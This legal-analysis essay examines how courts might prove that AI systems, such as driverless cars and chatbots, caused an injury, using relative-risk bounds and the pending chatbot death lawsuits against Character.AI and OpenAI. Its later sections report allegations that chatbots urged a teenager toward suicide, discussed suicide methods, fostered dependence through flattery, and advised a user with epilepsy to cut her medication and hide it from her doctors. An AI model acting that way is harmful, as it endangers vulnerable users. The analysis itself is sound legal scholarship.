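On December 31, 2025, the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the fourth edition of federal judges' standard guide to science, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). In the previous edition, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) treated epidemiology as evidence of general causation, since it studies populations and not the cause of one person's illness. The new chapter has different scientists among its authors but keeps much of the old content, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic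 Causes of Disease*, a critical review by a lawyer. The Second Circuit has already quoted the new chapter's statement that epidemiology can't prove causation by deduction but can sometimes support a very strong inference of it.

Some defense lawyers dispute the manual's neutrality. *Judicial Science Manual Under Fire* (Goldberg and Appel, 2026) reports criticism that scientists with ties to claimants' lawyers drafted parts of it. Parties that dislike what the manual says about causation will probably now raise this criticism, which may make the manual less useful for settling arguments.

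### When the relative risk is below 1

Toxic tort courts designed their method for exposures that make people ill more often. A driverless car or another AI system with a net benefit does the opposite. In the running example, serious injuries fall from 100 to 60 among a million users, so the relative risk is 0.6:

1 − 1 ÷ 0.6 = −67%

The formula divides the extra injuries in the exposed group by all its injuries. Here the group had 40 fewer injuries, so the result is negative and can't be a probability. For Waymo's injury crashes, with a relative risk of about 0.18, the formula gives roughly −460%. Neither figure means that the system injured nobody.

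Many drugs in toxic tort cases also had a net benefit, but the benefit and the harm were usually different conditions. Lipitor prevented heart attacks and caused diabetes, and the heart attacks it prevented didn't lower the relative risk for diabetes, which stayed above 1. A driverless car prevents some collisions and may cause others, and a chatbot might talk one user out of suicide and encourage it in another. Because the benefit and the harm are then the same kind of outcome, the relative risk combines them.

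This puts a developer with good data in a strong position. Courts are strictest about general causation when many studies suggest that a product is harmless, and a large fall in injuries looks like the same kind of evidence. The argument fails for cars, because nobody needs a study to show that a car can run someone over. It is a bigger threat to people suing over chatbots, if developers ever produce such studies. They could reply by citing *Ruffin*, where the expert's evidence was about a single chemical and failed partly because he had not shown that Ruffin was exposed to it. Similarly, a study of other chatbots may be weak evidence about the model and version that a particular person used.

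A claimant can also look for a narrower type of injury that has become more common. This works very well for injuries that human drivers almost never cause, such as the dragging in San Francisco, which resembles a signature disease. It works less well when the increase is moderate. In the earlier example, where cyclist deaths rise from 20 to 30, the relative risk is 1.5 and the probability of causation is 33%, so each cyclist's family would not meet the doubling rule.

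Ruling out other causes doesn't solve the problem either. A doctor can find out whether a patient smoked, because the competing causes of her disease are facts about her own life. The competing explanation for a self-driving car's crash is that a human driver would have crashed too, but there was no such driver, so nobody can check whether he would have been drunk.

The remaining option is to compare the product with a safer version, as the women in *XYZ v Schering* did. In the running example, change A would have cut injuries from 60 to 45. The relative risk of the system as sold is then 60 ÷ 45, or 1.33, which is above 1, but the probability that the missing change injured a given user is only 25%. To pass 50%, the claimant would need a version that brought injuries below 30. She could prove that leaving out change A made the design defective and still lose, because 45 of the 60 people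 would have been injured anyway and the group figures don't show whether she is one of them.

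## What average figures reveal about one injured user

The formula behind the doubling rule gives a negative number for a system with a net benefit, so courts can't use it to decide whether such a system injured someone. Statisticians have shown that average injury rates usually give a range for the probability that a system caused one person's injury. For a system that reduces injuries overall, the range often runs from 0% to 100%. Better data, or evidence about the event itself, can narrow it.

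The probability of causation is the probability that an injured user would have been safe without the system. Even a huge randomized trial can't measure it directly, because each participant either uses the system or doesn't.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain the problem using Juanita's case, one of the test cases in the Lipitor litigation. If Juanita were still deciding whether to take the drug, she would want to know the risk of diabetes with and without it, and she could learn both from a trial. But she has already taken Lipitor and developed diabetes. She now needs to know whether she would have developed diabetes anyway, which nobody can ever observe.

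### The range that averages allow

Dawid and Musio give the tightest limits that the two injury rates allow:

lowest possible probability = the larger of 0 and 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

highest possible probability = the smaller of 1 and (share of people unharmed without the system) ÷ (share harmed with it)

Both limits come from counting, which is easiest to see with a benefit. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) gives an example in which 30 of every 100 people with a headache recover within half an hour if they take aspirin, and 12 of every 100 recover if they don't. At most 12 of the 30 people who recovered after taking aspirin would have done so anyway, so the aspirin cured at least 18 of them, or 60%. It could have cured all 30, since 88 of every 100 people would still have had a headache without it. If Ann took aspirin and recovered, the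 probability that it cured her is therefore between 60% and 100%.

The lower limit can be enough to win a case. The same article discusses Mediator, a French diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those who took it were 3.1 times as likely to be hospitalized with heart valve disease. If that figure is right, the drug caused at least 68% of the cases among patients who took it. Allowing for the study's margin of error, the minimum lies between 58% and 75%.

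In the running example, the relative risk is 0.6, so the lower limit on the probability that the system caused a given user's injury is 0. The upper limit is 100%, because 999,900 people would have been safe without the system, far more than the 60 it could have injured. Neither the developer nor an injured user can therefore use the average to prove whether the system caused her injury. Since she has the burden of proof, she loses if she has no other evidence.

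The upper limit only matters when harm is common. Suppose that after three months, 70 of every 100 people with depression are still depressed without a chatbot, and 60 of every 100 are still depressed with one. Only 30 would have recovered without the chatbot, so it can have caused at most 30 of the 60 cases, or 50%. The more-likely-than-not standard requires more than 50%, so a developer could use this average to defeat a claim by a typical user. Deaths and serious injuries are far too rare for this defense to work.

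These limits depend on two assumptions. The claimant must resemble the people in the data, and her use of the system must be unrelated to how she would respond to it. A randomized trial satisfies the second assumption, but ordinary usage figures often don't. Here again, the question must specify a comparison case. Dawid and Musio ask whether Juanita's diabetes is supposed to result from taking 80 milligrams instead of none or instead of 40.

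Many injuries are also a matter of degree. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the limits to outcomes such as financial loss. One could then ask how likely it is that someone who lost $50,000 would have lost less than $10,000 without the system. The paper also suggests narrowing the range by assuming that people who would do badly without a treatment tend to do badly with it too. This assumption is often plausible, but it hardly helps with rare injuries. In the running example, it would lower the upper limit from 100% to 99.99%.

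### When the relative risk is below 2

Courts that use the doubling rule treat a relative risk below 2 as showing that the probability of causation is below 50%. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls this reasoning one of the most common errors experts make in court and says it has entered precedents and legislation. Ten years earlier, Greenland and his fellow epidemiologist James Robins had pointed out that the formula behind the rule gives only a minimum for the probability of causation.

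The formula can miss some of the harm because it counts only the net increase in cases. In the Texas court's example in *Havner*, a drug raises the number of cases of a condition from 6 to 9 per 1,000, and the formula gives a 33% probability that the drug caused a given user's case. But if the drug prevented three of the original six cases and caused six new ones, there would still be nine cases, and the drug would have caused 67% of them.

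The formula gives the exact probability only if the exposure never prevents the injury in anyone. That may be a reasonable assumption about asbestos and mesothelioma, but it can't be true of an AI system with a net benefit, because such a system must prevent some injuries.

The formula can also miss injuries that the exposure only hastened. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that courts treat an exposure as a cause whether the injury would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The usual figures mostly count injuries that would never have happened without the exposure.

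*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two people who were exposed to something harmful and their unexposed twins. During the study, one exposed person dies and his twin dies later. The other pair survives. One person in each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a 0% probability that the exposure caused the exposed person's death. But the exposure hastened that death, the only one in the exposed group, so the right answer is 100%.

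Counting deaths per year of observation helps only a little. If the study lasts ten years, and one exposed person dies in year 5 and one unexposed person in year 8, there is one death in 15 years of observation among the exposed and one in 18 among the unexposed. The ratio of these rates is 1.2, which gives a probability of 17%.

A comparison of yearly totals does not show whether a system caused an injury that would otherwise have happened later the same year. This hardly matters for traffic accidents, because a pedestrian hit by a car would have been very unlikely to be hit later that year anyway. It could matter for chatbots, because one might lead someone to attempt suicide in March who would otherwise have done so in November.

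Defenders of the doubling rule have answers to all this. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), from a blog about tort law, sets out several of them:

- A defendant who only hastened an illness owes less than one who caused it, so proving acceleration is worth less to a claimant than it seems. Many modern studies also record when people become ill, and can detect acceleration if researchers look for it.
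- A claimant who says she was unusually vulnerable needs data about people like her. A relative risk of about 1.5 could mean that the risk is five times as high for a tenth of people and 1.1 times as high for everyone else. The probability of causation is at least 80% for the vulnerable tenth but might be only 9% for the others, and she has to show which group she is in.
- Claimants often have nothing but the average. If courts stop assuming that a claimant faced the average risk, she can't rule out that she belongs to a group that the exposure didn't affect or even protected.

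If the relative risk is 3, the exposure caused at least two-thirds of the cases among exposed people. This lower limit holds even if their risks differed, with the exposure affecting only some of them and protecting others. The claimant has to be typical of the exposed people who became ill, but she doesn't have to prove that she was as vulnerable as everyone else.

The blog's best point is about the burden of proof. Tortini concedes that objections like Greenland's may be true but says the party relying on them must produce the evidence. A range from 33% to 100% does not show that the probability is above 50%, so a claimant with a relative risk of 1.5 and no other evidence should still lose.

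However, she should lose only because she hasn't proved her case. The study doesn't disprove it, so any other evidence she has still matters. The philosopher Alex Broadbent argues in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* that a relative risk above 2 is necessary for proof only under restrictive biological assumptions. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, similarly concludes that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not, but may be informative in combination with other evidence. A judge who dismisses such a claim on the relative risk alone is treating the minimum probability of causation as the best estimate.

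### Finding a group that resembles the claimant

A claimant can sometimes make a much stronger case by using figures for a narrower group. Suppose 100,000 of the million users in the running example are teenagers, and the system makes them less safe but everyone else much safer.

| Group | Injuries without the system | Injuries with it | Relative risk | Lowest probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
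| 100,000 teenagers | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 900,000 other users | 90 | 35 | 0.39 | 0% |
| All users together | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0% |

At most 10 of the 25 injured teenagers would have been injured anyway, so the system injured at least 15 of them. An injured teenager can therefore show a probability of at least 60% that the system caused her injury, even though the system reduces the total number of injuries by 40. The figures don't help an injured adult. If we know that someone is one of the 60 injured users but not her age, the minimum probability is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

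The numbers are small, so the relative risk calculated from them is uncertain. If they came from a trial with 100,000 teenagers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 1.2 to 5.2. At the bottom of that range, the minimum probability would be 17% instead of 60%.

A harder problem is that every claimant belongs to many groups. Suppose half of the teenagers use the system under a parent's supervision. Injuries fall from 5 to 4 in this half and rise from 5 to 21 in the unsupervised half, so the totals for teenagers are the same as before. An unsupervised teenager can now show a probability of at least 76% that the system caused her injury. A supervised teenager had a good case based on the figures for all teenagers but has none based on the figures for supervised teenagers, even though her injury is the same.

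In principle, a court should use the narrowest group of users for which there are reliable figures. But dividing users into smaller groups leaves fewer injuries to count in each, and a lawyer who tries 20 groups will probably find one whose injury rate looks alarming by chance. The developer's lawyers can search for a reassuring group in the same way. A court should therefore give more weight to a group that someone had a reason to examine before seeing the results. For most chatbots, teenagers would be such a group, since developers already treat them differently.

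People can miss a rare harm if they look only at a reassuring average, so it is sometimes right to look more closely after the event. In March 2021, a few people developed blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, although Dawid and Musio note that clots were less common among vaccinated people than in the general population. Attention then turned to a rare type of clot in the brain. Writing that year, Dawid and Musio saw no evidence that the vaccine caused those clots either, but European regulators soon listed unusual clots with low blood platelets as a very rare side effect.

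The group also has to be defined by something that was true before the person used the system. A claimant can't simply compare people who talked to a chatbot for four hours a day with people who talked to it for ten minutes, because the chatbot may have encouraged the long conversations. She may also need the developer's records to make any comparison, and a developer that publishes only its overall average withholds the figures most likely to help her.

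### How many people a system harms

Figures for subgroups also help to estimate the share harmed. In Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, the minimum is the extra injuries in all the groups that do worse with the system, added together. The maximum comes from counting, in each group, either the people injured with the system or the people who would have been safe without it, whichever is smaller. For the running example:

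minimum = 15 extra injuries among teenagers + 0 among other users = 15

maximum = 25 + 35 = 60

So the system injured between 15 and 60 people in a million. Without the breakdown by age, the range was 0 to 60. The system saved 40 more people than it injured, so it saved between 55 and 100.

Kallus shows that data like these almost never give an exact figure. Researchers can get one only if, within every group, they can predict with certainty what will happen to people either with the system or without it. The method also needs a randomized trial, or enough information about the users to make up for not having one.

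Kallus tried the method on a French experiment with three kinds of help for unemployed people: the standard service, extra counseling from a public agency and extra counseling from private firms. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Switching from private to public counseling slightly improved the average result, and the averages alone left open the possibility that the switch harmed no one. After Kallus accounted for the participants' characteristics, the smallest possible share of people harmed was above zero, so the switch must have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

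A result like this could help people suing over chatbots prove general causation. If a developer argues that its system can't cause an injury because injuries fell overall, they can cite the minimum of 15 per million. The result doesn't establish specific causation, though, because nobody knows which 15 of the 25 injured teenagers the system harmed. Kallus says identifying them is impossible for the same reason that the share harmed is uncertain.

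In *Path-specific harm decomposition* (September 2026), Yan, Frauen and colleagues try to find out how a treatment harms people as well as how many it harms. They separate harm that works through an intermediate step from harm that doesn't. They apply this method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families housing vouchers to move to better-off neighborhoods. Adults' mental health improved on average.

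The offer nevertheless worsened the mental health of an estimated 34% to 48% of adults. For harm unrelated to how poor the new neighborhood was, the range is 32% to 46%, and allowing for sampling error lowers the bottom of that range to 27%. For harm caused through the change in neighborhood poverty, the range is 4% to 94%, which is so wide that it provides almost no information.

These shares are surprisingly large, but they need to be treated with caution, partly because any worsening on a scale of psychological distress counts as harm, however slight. Also, although families received the offer at random, other factors influenced whether they ended up in richer or poorer neighborhoods. Dividing the harm by pathway is therefore valid only if the researchers measured everything that affected both where people lived and how they felt.

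The shares of people harmed through each pathway also don't add up to the share harmed overall. Yan and colleagues give an example in which each pathway harms half the population but helps the other half by the same amount, so nobody is worse off overall. A chatbot might similarly calm someone but lead her to see less of her friends. Evidence that one of these effects was harmful would not show that using the chatbot left her worse off overall.

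### Combining a trial with what people choose

Researchers decide who uses a system in a trial, but people usually decide for themselves, and their choices may indicate who is vulnerable. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much a claimant can gain by combining data from trials with data from ordinary use. They imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a painkiller.

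| Deaths per 1,000 people | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| In a randomized trial | 16 | 14 |
| When people choose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer relies on the trial, where the relative risk is 16 ÷ 14, which gives a probability of causation of only 12.5%. The figures for people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug look even better for the manufacturer, since those who took it died far less often than those who didn't.

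But Tian and Pearl prove that the drug killed Mr. A. Take 2,000 people, half of whom choose the drug:

1. The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 would die, or 28 of the 2,000.
2. When people choose for themselves, 28 of those who don't take the drug die. They would also die if the drug didn't exist, since they aren't taking it.
3. These people account for all 28 of the deaths that would occur without the drug. Nobody who chose the drug would therefore have died without it.
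4. Two people who chose the drug died, so the drug must have killed both of them.

The general formula for the lowest possible probability is:

(deaths when people choose − deaths if nobody used it) ÷ deaths among those who chose it

Here it is (30 − 28) ÷ 2, or 100%. It is this high because terminally ill patients happened to avoid the drug, so the people who took it would have survived without it. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to make the point.

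The same reasoning works for a system with a net benefit. Suppose a trial shows that if everyone used an AI system, injuries would fall from 10 to 8 per 1,000 people. When people choose for themselves, there are 13 injuries for every 1,000 people in the whole population, 4 among those who choose the system and 9 among those who don't. The nine injured non-users would also have been injured if the system had never existed. That accounts for 9 of the 10 injuries that would occur without it, so only one person who chose the system would have been injured anyway. But four of them were:

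(13 − 10) ÷ 4 = 75%

The system therefore caused at least three-quarters of the injuries among people who chose it. This would not be apparent from the developer's usual figures. The trial shows a net benefit, and if half the population chooses the system, users have 8 injuries per 1,000 while non-users have 18. The system harms the people it attracts, even though it would reduce injuries among those who avoid it from 9 to 4 per 500 people. Something like this could happen with a chatbot that is good for most people but appeals most to those likely to become dependent on it.

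This method doesn't require the system to be harmless to everyone it doesn't injure, and it allows for the fact that users differ from non-users. It does require that:

- the trial and the usage records cover the same population, the same version of the system and the same kinds of injury
- the system affects people in the same way whether they chose it or researchers assigned it to them
- one person's use of the system doesn't affect another person's chance of injury

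The last condition rules out most claims over driverless cars, which can hit people who never chose to use one. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the true injury rate without the system were 11 per 1,000 instead of 10, the minimum would fall from 75% to 50%, and the claimant would no longer have proved her case. A trial of a rare injury would need an enormous number of participants to tell 10 from 11 reliably. Some of them would also have to avoid both the system and competing products, which would be difficult to ensure with chatbots.

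### Replaying the event

Subgroup analyses and trials still describe groups, but a replay can provide evidence about one person. In a replay, engineers rerun the logged crash in a simulator, with safer software or a modeled human driver in control.

This fits one of the approaches Dawid and Musio describe. They keep some facts, such as the weather and the position of the other cars, the same in the real and imagined worlds and let the rest vary by chance. The probability of causation is then the share of imagined worlds in which the claimant is safe.

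Suppose a driverless car is going 30 miles per hour when a pedestrian steps out 80 feet ahead, and the car hits her. The car needs about 42 feet to stop with hard braking, and it travels 44 feet per second until the braking starts, so a human driver would have avoided her by braking within about 0.9 seconds. If 40% of drivers react that fast, the probability of causation is 40%. But if the car's log is off by 20 feet and she was actually 100 feet away, a driver would have had 1.3 seconds. Perhaps 75% of drivers could brake in that time, and she would win her case instead of losing it.

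A replay is most useful when the claimant says the developer should have used a safer version of its own software. In the running example, change A would have prevented 15 of the 60 injuries, so based on the average alone, each injured user has a 25% chance of being one of the 15. If the logs are good enough, engineers can replay all 60 events with change A. Fifteen of the replays should end without injury, which would be strong evidence of causation for those users and strong evidence against it for the other 45.

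The same method could reduce the uncertainty about an entire fleet. We can't work out from averages alone how many of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes would not have happened with human drivers. Suppose we estimated from replays that the number was 50. Since Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, its cars would have prevented about 891 and caused 50.

But a simulation is only as good as its assumptions, and a court should examine several of them:

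- **The driver.** A sober, attentive driver like the one Waymo models avoids more crashes than the average driver, so using that model makes it easier for a claimant to prove causation.
- **The starting point.** A replay that begins five seconds before impact assumes that a human driver would have reached the same place at the same speed. It leaves out crashes that a human would have avoided by slowing down a block earlier.
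- **Other people.** If the car brakes sooner, the pedestrian may stop or run, and the driver behind may react differently. The simulator has to guess what they would do.
- **The log.** The record comes from the same sensors and software that may have failed. Cruise's taxi lost track of the woman underneath it, so a replay based only on what the software had detected could have left her out.

Developers usually own the simulator and the logs, so a claimant's expert needs access to them. The expert can also test the simulator on real crashes involving human drivers, where the outcome is known. If the simulator often predicts that those drivers would have stopped in time, its result for the driverless car is weak evidence.

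What to hold fixed is partly a legal question. Dawid and Musio call the choice "a matter of imagination rather than science" and give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. If the companies had warned the public earlier, smokers would have lived longer and might have cost the states more. Assessing the states' claims requires imagining a world in which people were healthier but lived no longer than they actually did. A court that hears evidence from a replay must also decide which parts of the real event the imagined driver has to accept.

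Engineers can easily replay part of a chatbot conversation by giving another version of the model the same messages and seeing how it replies. Because its answers vary, they should do this many times. If the version the claimant used gives a dangerous reply in 30 of 100 attempts and a newer version does so in 2, the newer one would probably have answered her more safely. But a different reply would have led her to write something different next, and engineers can't tell from the log what that would have been.

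## How causation is argued in the chatbot death cases

Chatbot companies usually keep a record of what their systems write, so families suing over a chatbot death often know far more about the individual than a claimant in a drug case does. They can cite particular messages and the minute the chatbot sent each one. They still have to prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, and no court has decided that question for any of these deaths.

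### Where the cases stand

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces their last messages, as quoted in the court's opinion. The chatbot asked Sewell to come home, he asked what would happen if he came right away, and the chatbot urged him to do so. He took his own life moments later.

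In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of his mother's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The case settled before anyone tested the allegations, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. The parties to a similar Colorado case reached an agreement in principle in January 2026.

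Most of the death cases against OpenAI are now before one judge in San Francisco. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated 12 lawsuits and paused them until a judge could take over (*Order Re*, 2026). Some were over deaths, and others were brought by living users who said ChatGPT had harmed them. The claimants in one of the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, had opposed coordination. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the claimants' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). None of these cases has produced a verdict.

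On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states sued on October 14. Their suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can often prove that a company misled the public without proving what caused any particular death, so these suits may succeed without resolving causation in the families' cases.

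In the newest of the main cases, which doesn't involve suicide, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California on October 27, 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* identifies her as Bowen Wan, a software engineer who died in February, and adds the allegation that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors.

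### What each side says in Raine

Adam Raine, 16, began using ChatGPT for homework and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his confidant, isolated him from his family, discussed methods of suicide and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI never stopped the conversations, even though its monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

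OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading" of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI mainly argued that Adam had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and had told ChatGPT about changing the dose of a medication that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people.

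Some of this evidence is about Adam and some is about people in general:

| Evidence | Used by | About Adam or a group | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times | Parents | Adam | The count may include messages urging him to get help |
| His use rose steeply in early 2025 | Parents | Adam | He may have been getting worse for other reasons |
| Flattery, memory and a human-like manner make users dependent | Parents | Group | He may not have reacted like other users |
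| He had suicidal thoughts for years beforehand | OpenAI | Adam, but its weight depends on group rates | Most people with such thoughts survive |
| ChatGPT directed him to help over 100 times | OpenAI | Adam | It also kept talking to him |
| His medication carries a warning | OpenAI | Group | The drug may not have affected him |

Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is specific to him, but it supports OpenAI's case only if people with that history often die by suicide without a chatbot. In a 2023 federal survey, about one in five US high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Roughly 10 in 100,000 people of that age die by suicide each year. Even if all of those deaths were among the students who had considered it, the yearly risk for that group would be about 10 in 20,000, or 1 in 2,000. Adam's risk was probably higher, since OpenAI lists several risk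 factors, but his history alone did not make his death likely.

This doesn't prove his parents' case either. Teenagers with the same history who use ChatGPT also rarely die, and the important figure is how much more often they die than similar teenagers who don't use it. Nobody has published that comparison, but if they died three times as often, the doubling rule would give a probability of causation of at least 67%.

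The medication warning has the same problem. The best-known such warning, on antidepressants, is based on trials in which about 4% of young people taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with about 2% on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. If the family had sued the drug's manufacturer, that relative risk of 2 would not satisfy the doubling rule. But OpenAI doesn't have to prove that the medication caused his death, because the burden of proof is on his parents.

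The timing may be the parents' strongest evidence. In their amended complaint, filed in October 2025, they say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. They link this to OpenAI's February change to its safety guidelines. The same pattern might have appeared without the change if Adam's depression was deepening. But OpenAI changed the guidelines for all its users at once, so its records could be used to check whether conversations about self-harm also became longer or more frequent among other vulnerable users that month. If they did, the change would be a much more plausible explanation for what happened to Adam.

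### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which cut off the responsibility of anyone whose carelessness had come before it. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. In 1881 the US Supreme Court held that a railroad was not liable when a passenger it had injured in a collision killed himself eight months later.

One exception applies to hospitals and jails, which can be liable because they have custody of people and a duty to protect them. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant can also be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to kill himself. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable even if the person could have resisted the impulse. That may be one reason the Raines' amended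 complaint alleges deliberate misconduct, although deliberately weakening a safeguard is not the same as intending to distress anyone.

Many courts now ask whether the later act was foreseeable. The Raines address this in their complaint, calling Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." It is hard to call a suicide unforeseeable when the logs show that the company's own software repeatedly flagged the user's messages. OpenAI's defense on causation makes that argument even harder, because any evidence it finds in the chats that Adam was already at high risk is also evidence that it had warning.

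OpenAI can reply that software flagging a message is different from a person knowing about it. The company also can't easily tell which users will act, since it later estimated that more than 1 million a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. This is a reasonable argument against expecting staff to intervene in every case, but a weaker one for letting the software continue a conversation it has already flagged.

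Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user harms someone else. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes two cases about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, so two courts may have to interpret the same chats. A jury could conclude that the chats contributed to one death but not the other.

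OpenAI has made a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What "substantial factor" means

In California, where most of the cases are, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

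The "substantial factor" test is less generous to claimants than it sounds. Adam's parents don't have to show that ChatGPT mattered more than his depression, but they probably do have to show that he would not have died when he did without the defect. If he would have died that day anyway, ChatGPT was not a substantial factor in his death, even if it made his last weeks worse.

Under the test, a company can't win just by proving that the user was already ill. If both the illness and the chatbot's replies were necessary for the death, each caused it, much as smoking and asbestos can jointly cause one lung cancer. A defendant also has to take people as it finds them, so it can't escape liability by showing that a healthier user would have survived the same conversations.

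In one of the cases filed in October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT led him, over about three months, to believe that life was suffering and death was freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he was a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide.

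This is the process of elimination that toxic tort experts use, and its reliability depends on which causes they can check. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that more than half of the people who died by suicide in the 27 states it studied had no known mental health condition. A clean history therefore makes the known causes less likely, but it doesn't leave the chatbot as the only possible cause. The content of the chats is better evidence in this case. If Mathias first expressed certain beliefs after ChatGPT introduced them, and then repeated them to friends or in a final note, his family would have evidence linking the product to his state of mind that no group study could provide.

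### Would a different design have changed the outcome?

Chat logs are better evidence of what the chatbot did than of what the user thought. Sewell Setzer's log shows that the character told him to come home, and the timing suggests that he understood this as encouragement to die. But the log doesn't show whether he had already decided to die. In the case of Zane Shamblin, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes an affectionate farewell that ChatGPT sent after he said it was time to end his life. The message is shocking, and a jury may well find it negligent. But the hours before it could matter more for causation, because a different reply then might still have changed his mind.

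Both sides can also quote selectively, with plaintiffs picking the worst messages and the company picking the referrals to crisis lines. An expert should therefore read every conversation, including those from days when nothing went wrong. Even the full chat record leaves out what the person told family, friends or another chatbot.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. That suggests another referral would not have saved him, which weakens any claim that ChatGPT should simply have recommended a crisis line more often. It also suggests that the referrals weren't working, which supports the parents' argument that the system should have ended the conversations or alerted someone. The parents would need to show what Adam would probably have done if it had, since he might have told his mother or opened a different chatbot.

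The claim has two parts, and uncertainty about each reduces the overall probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a safer version would have handled the crucial conversations properly, and a 50% chance that the user would have survived if it had:

90% × 50% = 45%

The family would lose, even though the safer version would almost certainly have behaved better. Engineers can estimate the 90% by rerunning the conversations with another model. Someone else has to estimate the 50%, such as a psychiatrist who studies the person's life and what usually helps people in a similar state.

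In the epilepsy case, Bowen Wan's parents must likewise show that she would not have reduced her medication the way she did without ChatGPT's advice, and that the reduction killed her. The second part is easier to prove here, because doctors know that stopping anti-seizure drugs can bring seizures back, and medical records may show when hers returned. The chat log could settle much of the first part, because a schedule that she asked for and then followed dose by dose is strong evidence that she relied on it. OpenAI could still look for signs that she had decided to stop before she asked.

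Older versions of a chatbot can be especially useful as evidence that a safer design was possible. The Raines allege that OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 the company replaced this with an instruction not to end such conversations. If that is right, OpenAI had already used the safer design and can't easily call it impossible. California bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but the state's highest court decided in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. Jurors hearing a strict liability claim could therefore also learn about the improvements OpenAI made after Adam died.

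Internal safety tests are better evidence of what a company knew than of what would have saved someone. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test that checks the model's responses to single worrying messages would miss this weakness, and a company that relied on such tests may have been careless. But to prove causation, the family needs evidence that the safeguards failed in Adam's own conversations and that better ones would have kept working.

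### The social media trials

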